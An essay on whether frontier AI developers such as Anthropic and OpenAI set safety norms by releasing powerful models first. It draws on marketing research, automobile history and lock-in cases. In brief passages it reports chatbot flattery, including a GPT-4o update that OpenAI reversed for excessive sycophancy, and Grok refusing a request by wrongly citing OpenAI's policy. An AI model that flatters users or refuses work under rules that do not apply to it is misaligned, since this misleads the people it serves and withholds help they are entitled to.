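# First-mover advantage in setting safety norms for powerful technologies

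## The argument for going first, and what it assumes

In economics, a first-mover advantage is the benefit a company gains by entering a market before its competitors. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar claim about safety. They argue that because powerful AI is dangerous, a careful company should be among the first to build and release it. In their view, the companies that go first shape the industry's habits, the laws and what the public expects, and a careful company that held back would leave that influence to less careful ones.

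The argument's main advocates are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his version of the argument the "race to the top". OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment". Some critics want binding law to set safety norms, instead of relying on companies to lead by example. Others think nobody should be building the most powerful systems, at least for now.

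### What "first" means, and first at what

Strictly, a first mover is the first actor to put a technology into wide use, but a company can also be the first to invent a technology or the leader in what it can do. These are often different companies. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told TIME for its 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* that he also wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI became the first mover in chatbots when it launched ChatGPT later in 2022, and the race began anyway. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system then open to the public.

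The distinction matters because different ways of being first influence different people. Ordinary users form their idea of a chatbot from the one they happen to use, so wide deployment influences them most, while competing developers watch whoever is ahead.

The things a first mover might shape also differ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleague Jakub Pachocki have compared AI to the car: Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, credited seatbelts, traffic laws, driver's licenses and crash tests with making cars broadly beneficial. Driving supplies an example of each kind of influence:

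- A norm is a shared understanding of how actors in a given role should behave, backed by approval and disapproval. Drivers let each other merge in turn, and glare at the one who doesn't.
- A standard is a written technical or procedural specification that many actors follow, by choice or by law, such as the document that sets how much force a seatbelt must withstand.
- A public expectation is what users and citizens take for granted about how a technology will behave and who answers for its harms. Someone buying a car assumes that the brakes work, and that the manufacturer will pay if they don't.

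One can exist without the others. Every carmaker may follow a standard that no driver has ever heard of.

### Five premises

The argument for going first depends on five premises, each of which could be false. Its advocates don't usually set it out in steps.

1. *The technology is coming whoever abstains.* The AI blogger Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. In a weak form (somebody will build powerful AI eventually) this is easy to grant, and it doesn't support much. The argument needs something stronger: if the careful company stays out, the technology arrives at about the same time and in hands no more careful. If one capable developer's refusal, or an agreement among several, delayed powerful AI by many years, the premise would be false.

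2. *A careful developer can reach the front, and is still careful when it gets there.* Anthropic's rise from a startup to Claude 3 in three years settles the first half. The second half is harder, because staying at the front is so expensive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public, put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also found in it the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The premise fails if developers can keep their place only by giving up the precautions that made it worth having them there.

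3. *Its conduct there changes what rivals, lawmakers or the public do.* What counts is the counterfactual effect: the difference between what happens if the company takes part and what would have happened without it. If rivals would have adopted the same practices anyway, or if they adopt the name of a practice without its substance, the premise fails. Judging this is hard even in a favorable case. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that their access fell short of Altman's promise, and OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting commitments it had made to the White House in the meantime. Anthropic's example probably did something here. How much is anyone's guess.

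4. *The change lasts.* If rivals drop a practice the first time it delays a product, the leader has bought very little. Some early choices do persist through lock-in, a state in which switching has become too costly even if a better option exists. Lock-in preserves bad choices just as well as good ones, though, so the argument needs the first mover to have chosen well at a time when everyone knew least.

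5. *The gain exceeds the harm of speeding everyone up.* Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful leader's example brings this down to 9%. Suppose also that the leader's presence makes the technology arrive a year sooner, and that safety researchers would have used the year to bring the risk down to 8%. Then going first has made the world more dangerous, even though every rival copied the leader. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that the real numbers look like this, and an advocate has the same difficulty in showing that they don't.

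The belief that the technology is coming anyway is also in tension with the belief that one company's conduct changes how the others behave. As the number of developers grows, a single refusal to build matters less, but an example has to reach more companies, and at least one is more likely to ignore it. The argument works best when there are too many developers for one abstention to stop the technology but few enough that they watch each other closely.

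### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic's original case for building frontier models rested more on research than on setting an example. In 2023 it argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that proving large models dangerous would require experimenting on them. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, so it published little of its work on raising capabilities and gave few demonstrations. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

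This rationale would hold even if nobody copied Anthropic. It also doesn't require being first, since a developer close behind the leader can study nearly the same systems. So although there is plenty of evidence that access to frontier models has produced good safety research, it has little bearing on whether going first sets norms.

The same 2023 statement sketches a range of scenarios, including one in which nobody should go first. In that scenario, the most pessimistic, making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible, and Anthropic's job is to sound the alarm. Anthropic added that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. That belief is awkward for a developer, because the evidence for stopping may arrive too late to act on.

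Amodei makes the argument from example more clearly in the TIME profile. He hoped that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. The policy is a frontier safety framework, which is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe dangers and matching safeguards to what it finds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies by the time of the profile.

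In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) argues that the pressure works in three ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract the best recruits, which gives competitors a reason to match them. Detailed public accounts of the risks also improve society's oversight of the whole industry. His most concrete evidence is about recruits. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

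This is plausible, but the evidence is Amodei's own testimony, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz also worried that candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit have a reason to name a practice Anthropic is proud of, whether or not it influenced them. The mechanism also puts little pressure on a developer that doesn't compete for the same people.

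Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that one company shows careful development can work, and competition for staff, and sometimes for customers and good press, then pushes the others to follow. He said explicitly that he is not calling for a sprint in which careful developers try to finish before careless ones. He also conceded what he called a real tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

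The argument therefore depends on how much weaker the race to the top is for a company that isn't leading, and Amodei has described this in different ways. In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate who had published a list of complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. One of Calvin's complaints was about a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that better. A footnote to the November essay contains a much milder claim, that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, only not quite as powerfully.

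The statements are compatible if "at the frontier" includes a close second. But if the footnote is right, a careful company could stay just behind the leader, keep most of its influence and speed up the race less. That would be a reason to follow, and Anthropic would need some other reason to lead.

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants the frontier to move more slowly, but does not want Anthropic to slow down alone. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes the company's explanation from June 2026: a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could make everyone less safe.

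### OpenAI and iterative deployment

OpenAI adopted an early form of the argument in its 2018 charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also committed to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project had compatible values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The logic is sound, because a company that wants to go first only because others are careless has no reason to compete with a careful leader. In practice, each company has to decide whether a rival is careful enough to assist, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing.

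Iterative deployment is a separate idea, in which a developer releases a series of increasingly powerful systems, and both it and society learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the full model only after it had seen no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered the stronger GPT-3 only as a service running on its own computers, partly so that it could respond to misuse after release.

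OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets out the doctrine in full. The company argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to experience the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low. It also said it would change course if at some point the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", outweighed the benefits.

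The argument depends on progress being smooth. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, in which case developers can learn little from today's systems about the one that matters. It now expected a continuous series of systems, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and it now attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the older view. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history and said the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, iterative deployment has always allowed for holding a model back.

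OpenAI's statements from 2026 put more emphasis on delaying work for safety reasons. In April, Altman (2026) still held in *Our principles* that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", though he added that this was not the company's only safety strategy. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

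Altman had explained part of the shift in September. According to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*, he said that earlier safety frameworks dealt mostly with deploying finished models, and that attention now had to turn to what happens during development. This exposes a gap in the doctrine, because society can learn from a product it uses but not from an accident during training, unless the developer reports it.

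Iterative deployment also relies less on imitation than the race to the top does. The public and lawmakers can learn from ChatGPT even if rivals don't copy OpenAI's safety practices. But the approach does depend on rivals not making a sudden leap, which would end the gradual transition for everyone.

### The opposing positions

Advocates of binding rules object that a company's example influences only those willing to follow it, while law also binds the careless. They also distrust rules that the companies design for themselves. In a comment that accompanies the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik says the big AI firms have proposed a form of regulation that amounts to self-regulation. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. His November essay proposes federal legislation, and he wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that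 nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The remaining dispute is whether a leading company makes good law more likely or bends the law toward its own interests.

Other critics favor abstention, which means declining, for reasons of safety or ethics, to build or release a technology one could build. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*). A campaign called Team Human, described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), demands an international agreement to slow AI down. This position is less absolute than abstention and addresses the worry about careless rivals by trying to bind them too.

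Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practice, and drawing its rivals into both races. He considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate, so he thinks the trade is a bad one. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, Amodei's case for building assumes that others will go ahead regardless. If not, it depends on his confidence that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, or would notice in time that it couldn't.

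## How the first widely used product shapes what people expect

A first mover can influence the public directly, through its product. Someone who has never used a chatbot has no settled view of how often it should refuse a request or how confident it should sound. The first chatbot they use regularly may give them one. If so, its makers influence what people expect of later chatbots, even if rivals and lawmakers ignore them.

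Marketing researchers have studied this process since the 1980s, mostly to explain why some early brands keep their lead for decades.

### How people learn what to want

Carpenter and Nakamoto (1989), in *Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage*, wrote that people have only vague preferences before they try a new kind of product. A century earlier, they pointed out, few people could have had a strong opinion about how sweet or fizzy a cola should be. When people try the first brand and it works, they credit the features it happens to have, because they have nothing to compare it with. Vaseline, a clear and very pure petroleum jelly, went on sale in 1880 as a treatment for wounds. Buyers found that it worked and inferred that a good petroleum jelly is clear and pure.

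The experience changes two things, which a formula in the paper keeps apart. Suppose a product has two features, x and y. Person i then values brand j at

v_ij = β_i |x_j − x_i*| + γ_i |y_j − y_i*|

where x_i* and y_i* are the levels the person considers ideal, and β_i and γ_i set how much value a brand loses by being far from each ideal. The first brand pulls the ideals toward its own features. It also changes the weights, so that people care more about whatever the first brand is good at. Vaseline's buyers came to prefer clear jelly to cloudy jelly, and to care more about clearness than about thickness.

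The first brand also becomes the standard for judging others in its category, as Kleenex did for tissues. People compare a close copy with the original and tend to prefer the original, even when the copy is cheaper. Unlike lock-in through compatibility, this advantage doesn't require switching to be expensive, but it does depend on people being unsure which features are best. Carpenter and Nakamoto expected no shift in preference toward the first brand where people can find out which features are best.

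They tested the theory by inventing markets in which they controlled which brand came first. In one experiment, 48 business students read about imaginary software for finding student financial aid. Brand G found 6–8 sources of aid in 40 minutes. Brand K was easier to use and found 18–20 sources, but it took 90 minutes. Both cost $49.95. Half the students read about G first and half about K, and all imagined buying the program and obtaining aid with it. Some then wrote down which features had led to this success, while others read what appeared to be an expert analysis of the ideal program. Next, the students saw the remaining five brands, which included a $29.95 copy of G and another of K, and described their own ideal. An hour later they divided 100 points among the six brands.

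Among students who worked out the reasons for themselves, G received about twice as many points as K when G came first, and the pattern reversed when K came first. Their ideal program was also closer to whichever brand they had seen first. The expert analysis removed the first brand's advantage overall, although some students stuck with that brand even when the experts favored something else.

The evidence about ideals is weaker than the evidence about choices. The shift in ideals is statistically reliable only when the analysis combines three features and compares students who had expert advice with students who didn't. Among students without advice, the shift in any single feature could have been chance. Each combination of first brand and advice had only 12 students.

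A second experiment, with 55 students and down quilts, gave a cleaner result. Each student started with a quilt that had either a mixed goose-and-duck filling and a cotton cover, or a pure goose filling and a synthetic cover. None of the students had slept under either quilt, but the researchers told them that the first one had performed well. The students later ranked eight unnamed quilts, and the researchers used these rankings to calculate where each student would place the two original combinations. The cotton quilt came out 1.75 places above the synthetic one among students who had started with it, and 1.57 places below among those who had started with the synthetic quilt.

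Both experiments were short, and none of the features involved safety. But the mechanism seems likely to be strong for safety. Users can tell within minutes whether a product is convenient, but safety is much harder to judge because serious harms are rare and often fall on somebody else. A person whose first chatbot works well may therefore conclude that its level of caution is about right, whatever that level is. This would help careless first movers as much as careful ones.

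The software experiment suggests two ways that others could weaken a first mover's influence. Given the effect of the expert analysis, credible outside advice about what a safe product looks like might replace much of what people learned from the first one. Rivals might also weaken that influence by resembling each other. The first brand's lead over its own copy shrank when students saw the competing brand and that brand's copy as very similar, so two companies that share a different approach may look like an alternative rather than an oddity.

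### The first popular product

In these experiments, everyone tries the first brand and it always works. Real pioneers rarely have both advantages. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied how pioneers had fared, using data on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier research had put pioneers' average market share at around 30%, but it relied on databases that left out failed companies and on companies' own accounts of when they had entered the market. In one of the databases, 52% of businesses classed themselves as pioneers.

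Golder and Tellis instead searched magazines and books for accounts written while each market was forming. They could identify the first seller in 36 of the categories. In those, 47% of pioneers had failed, their average market share was 10%, and only 11% still led the market. Many of the supposed pioneers had predecessors that people had forgotten. Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers, and Trommer's Red Letter sold light beer 14 years before Miller Lite.

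The companies that led during a market's first period of rapid growth had done far better than the pioneers. Only 8% of these early leaders had failed, and 53% still led. On average they had entered 13 years after the pioneers, or 5 years after them in categories created since World War II. Part of the contrast comes from the method, because Golder and Tellis chose early leaders by their success and pioneers by their date of entry. Still, a company could clearly enter years late and become the one people remember. In a later article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?*, Golder and Tellis attributed lasting leadership to vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets, none of which favors a careful company over a careless one.

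Pioneers do better in some other data. *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?* (Robinson and Min, 2002) compared 167 pioneers in industrial goods with 267 early followers and found that 66% of the pioneers survived for ten years, against 48% of the followers. The novelty of the product may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University dissertation that also covers industrial goods, separates improvements on existing products from really new ones. Among the improvements, 184 pioneers had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers. Among the really new products, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers, though with so few pioneers a modest advantage would be easy to miss. Chatbots for the general public were closer to a really new product.

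Marvin Lieberman, who helped popularize the term "first-mover advantage," says in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* that being first is better only in some circumstances. Slow technological change seems to be one of them. The article also describes research on European mobile-phone companies, which found that the pioneers of 2G networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when 3G arrived. This suggests that an early lead in AI may not last.

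The psychology is compatible with the findings about failed pioneers. In *Reflections on "Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage"* (1994), Carpenter and Nakamoto responded to those findings by arguing that the advantage goes to whichever company shapes tastes. They argued that this can be a later entrant, although shaping tastes is easier early on, while preferences are still forming. The product that shapes expectations is therefore often the first popular one. ChatGPT fits this description because a mass audience took it up, although Meta had already released a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, and Google and Anthropic had chatbots that they were holding back, partly out of caution.

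A careful company therefore achieves little just by launching early. If few people use its product, the company has helped start a race and taught the public almost nothing.

### How motorists shifted the blame

The makers of a technology can also change expectations long after it arrives. Altman and Pachocki's comparison of AI to the car is unflattering in one respect, because in the 1920s the car industry changed ideas about safety on American streets in its own favor.

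According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), most city people in 1910, including many motorists, thought that streets weren't for fast driving. If a motorist hurt someone while driving faster than older vehicles could go, they blamed the motorist alone. Judges and juries usually took the pedestrian's side, and many people thought that children had a right to play in the street. Between 1920 and 1929, traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans, three or four times the toll of the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

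In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off its engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's motoring interests ran a large, well-funded campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly. But the scare over the petitions convinced the wider industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

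As part of the effort, motoring groups promoted the term "jaywalker" through city safety campaigns. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so the term implied that someone didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a parade in New York a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

The industry also tried to influence how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for recording accidents. It collected the completed forms, decided who had been at fault, and sent the papers its statistics. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it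 was newly fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of all accidents.

In Los Angeles, a commission dominated by motoring interests sponsored a traffic code that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. When the code took effect in January 1925, police at first blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passersby would stare and laugh. The code became a model for other cities. By 1930 most Americans accepted, willingly or not, that streets were mainly for cars.

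The extent of the industry's responsibility for this is open to dispute. The speed of cars alone could push people off the road, and Scott Bottles, another historian whom Norton discusses, argues that people in Los Angeles chose the car because they preferred driving. But the change seems unlikely to have been wholly spontaneous, since the industry planned so much of it in advance.

The episode weakens the case for going first in two ways. A careful first mover would hope to set public expectations about who is responsible for a product's harms, but the motoring interests shifted that responsibility from drivers to the people they hit. The stricter expectation had also come first, yet it didn't last. Critics tried to counter "jaywalker" with "jay driver", but the term never caught on. Norton thinks this was partly because nobody as powerful as the car industry backed it.

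### What people learned from ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the chatbot refused many harmful requests, often reminded users that it was only a language model, attached warnings to medical and legal answers, and apologized readily when anyone corrected it.

Later chatbots have kept some of these habits. The leading ones still refuse certain dangerous requests, and most still behave like an eager assistant, sometimes to the point of flattery. The warnings have largely gone, even though the first popular product included them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive models from several companies and found a medical disclaimer in about 26% of answers in 2022 and about 1% in 2025.

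The habits that survived may not have come from ChatGPT either. Anthropic's researchers were already training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless in 2021, so several developers may have reached similar designs independently.

A first mover's habits can reach rivals who never decided to copy them. Developers train new AI models on text from the web, and by 2023 the web contained a great deal of text written by ChatGPT. In December of that year, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request on the grounds that it would violate OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin of xAI explained that Grok had accidentally picked this up from ChatGPT's output in its training data.

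ChatGPT has the reach to shape what users expect. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 used ChatGPT, 24% used Google's Gemini and 6% used Claude. If people learn what to expect from the chatbot they use, then OpenAI has the most influence on those expectations. Anthropic, which argues hardest for setting an example, would have to influence norms mainly by other means.

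It is harder to establish whether people have learned their expectations this way. Carpenter and Nakamoto's method would be a good way to test this. Researchers would give beginners chatbots with different levels of caution, without telling anyone which level is best, and then see what they want from their next chatbot. There is still time to run this study, since 51% of adults in Pew's February survey didn't use chatbots at all.

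When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT for more than a year. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, conceded that withdrawing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

The protesters had firm expectations, which constrained even the company that had created them. But many of them missed GPT-4o's warmth, which had already caused trouble. In April OpenAI had reversed an update to the model because it flattered users too much, which the company recognized as a safety concern. If a developer later decides that its product is too agreeable, users may object to changing it.

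It's also unclear how much the order of products mattered here. GPT-4o was not the first model in ChatGPT, so people may have become attached to the model they used most, or thought it was better. Although the protest was loud, it is poor evidence of what a typical user wanted.

### Public concern before and after ChatGPT

Surveys cover more typical people but ask about something broader. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the results through June 2026, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), with Pew's separate figures on ChatGPT use.

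| Year | More concerned (all adults) | More concerned (ages 18–29) | More excited (all adults) | Use ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 9% | 44% |

Pew Research Center found that concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, and it has barely changed since among adults as a whole. ChatGPT is the most obvious possible cause of the rise.

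A before-and-after comparison can't show that ChatGPT changed what people expect, because the whole country was exposed to it at the same time, leaving no group without ChatGPT for comparison. Other events in those months could also have changed expectations. Microsoft and Google released their own chatbots, OpenAI released the more powerful GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed public warnings about the dangers of AI. Some of these events were partly reactions to ChatGPT, so it isn't obvious whether to count them as part of its effect.

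The "before" figure also comes from interviews held about two weeks after the launch, on December 12–18, 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). This probably matters little, since the result was almost the same as in 2021.

Other figures suggest that most people's worry about AI didn't come from using ChatGPT. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points among people who hadn't heard much. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, and as that share more than doubled, overall concern stayed flat. The exception is adults under 30, whose concern rose from 39% to 55% between 2024 and 2026. But over the same period, the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and that fear has little to do with how cautiously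 a chatbot answers questions.

Pew's question is also a poor measure of what people expect from AI products, which is what the argument for going first is about. Someone can be worried about AI and still expect a chatbot to refuse to help with a poisoning. Pew's question about trust comes closer. In February 2026, 59% of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Trust might have fallen further if leading developers had been less careful in those two years, but there is no sign that their example increased it.

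## How early technical choices become hard to replace

Some technical choices can last long after the reason for them has gone because, like the side of the road people drive on, they are hard to change unless everyone changes together. A chatbot's level of caution is different, since a user who dislikes it can switch to another chatbot alone. If a careful first mover could build a safety practice into a choice that everyone has to share, its rivals would keep the practice even if they had no interest in safety.

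### A model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how early technical choices become hard to replace. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can lock an economy in to one technology, even if it isn't the best one. The model covers technologies with increasing returns, meaning they become more useful as more people adopt them. This can happen because users gain from being compatible with each other, or because makers learn from experience and improve the design.

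Suppose that technologies A and B are competing. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses one technology for good. Half of them lean toward A and half toward B. What they get also depends on n(A) and n(B), the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who leans toward A | 10 + n(A) | 6 + n(B) |
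| Person who leans toward B | 6 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

The first few people follow their own taste. But suppose that A happens to reach 8 adopters while B has 3. Someone who leans toward B would now get 14 from A and only 13 from B, so they choose A. Their choice makes A more attractive still to the next person. Once A leads by 5, everybody chooses it from then on. (At a lead of 4, a person who leans toward B is indifferent.)

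Until one technology leads by 5, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. If indifferent people follow their own taste, the contest takes 25 arrivals on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. But if a company signs up three users for A before B goes on sale, A's chance rises to 80%.

Neither technology is better overall in this example, so it doesn't matter much which one wins. It matters more if each adopter adds 2 to the value of B but only 1 to the value of A. If the first five people all lean toward A, which happens one time in 32, A still wins permanently. After 100 people have chosen A, a newcomer who leans toward A gets 110 from it, but would have gotten 206 from B if those 100 people had chosen B. This can happen even though each person chose what was best for them at the time.

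Reversing the outcome gets steadily more expensive as the lead grows. In the original example, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring people who lean toward B back to it when A leads by 5, but the subsidy has to exceed 46 when A leads by 50. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) concluded that small taxes or subsidies have no effect after lock-in.

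Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI. First, nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices, advertise or offer to make the two compatible. AI companies do all of these. Second, each additional user always makes a technology more valuable to later users. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if their returns level off. In the original example, if users after the third add nothing, someone who leans toward B can never get more than 9 from A and can always get at least 10 from B, so neither technology can take the whole market.

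### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed if a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs that avoided the jamming problem were appearing. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

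David's explanation was touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. People first learned it on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, but a manufacturer could change its machines' layout cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. David considered QWERTY the wrong standard, partly because of US Navy experiments from the 1940s. In those experiments, typists who switched to August Dvorak's patented layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

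Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They made their case again in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), after tracking down a copy of the Navy study. The Navy had compared Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists it had compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a later investigator, Dvorak himself ran the Navy's experiment.

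Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who kept practicing on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that anyone can change the layout of a computer keyboard at almost no cost, and that few people do.

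*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) concludes that QWERTY was close to the best design for Sholes's machine, and that this was no accident. The machine tended to jam when a typist struck two letters whose metal bars sat side by side. In the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, QWERTY produces 146 such pairs and Dvorak's layout produces 2,358. The paper adds that this advantage had become less important by the 1900s, when typewriters with a different mechanism took over.

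That makes QWERTY a good example of what Arthur considered the most common kind of lock-in, where people adopt a technology for sound reasons and conditions then change. Galbraith and Kay disagree because they think QWERTY still performs well. The typing tests suggest that the keyboard has lasted partly because the alternatives offer so little improvement. In laboratory experiments, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also found no markets that stuck with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

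Lock-in seems to protect a choice best when nobody has much reason to change it. This is discouraging for a first mover that cares about safety, because many safety practices cost money or slow a product down. Rivals have a strong incentive to drop such a practice, and will keep it only if dropping it would make their products incompatible with everyone else's.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more serious case because the early choice of reactor affected safety. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, examined how light-water reactors came to dominate the industry. These reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

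In the early 1950s the US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and it chose a light-water design. The submarine, the *Nautilus*, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. To build a civilian power station quickly, US government engineers adapted a naval design for the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. Britain had already connected a gas-cooled reactor to its grid in 1956, and in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

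American manufacturers of light-water reactors had experience building them for the navy, and they had government support. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold nuclear power stations at fixed prices to get the market going, and lost money on them. Each order gave them more experience, which made the next buyer more confident. The United States also helped European countries build light-water plants, and in 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design. Most of the world's power reactors now use light water.

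Cowan argued that this early lead in experience, more than any proven superiority, explains the outcome. No one, including Cowan, can show that another design would have been better, because none of the alternatives received as much money or practice. Most claims that a market has locked in the wrong technology have the same problem.

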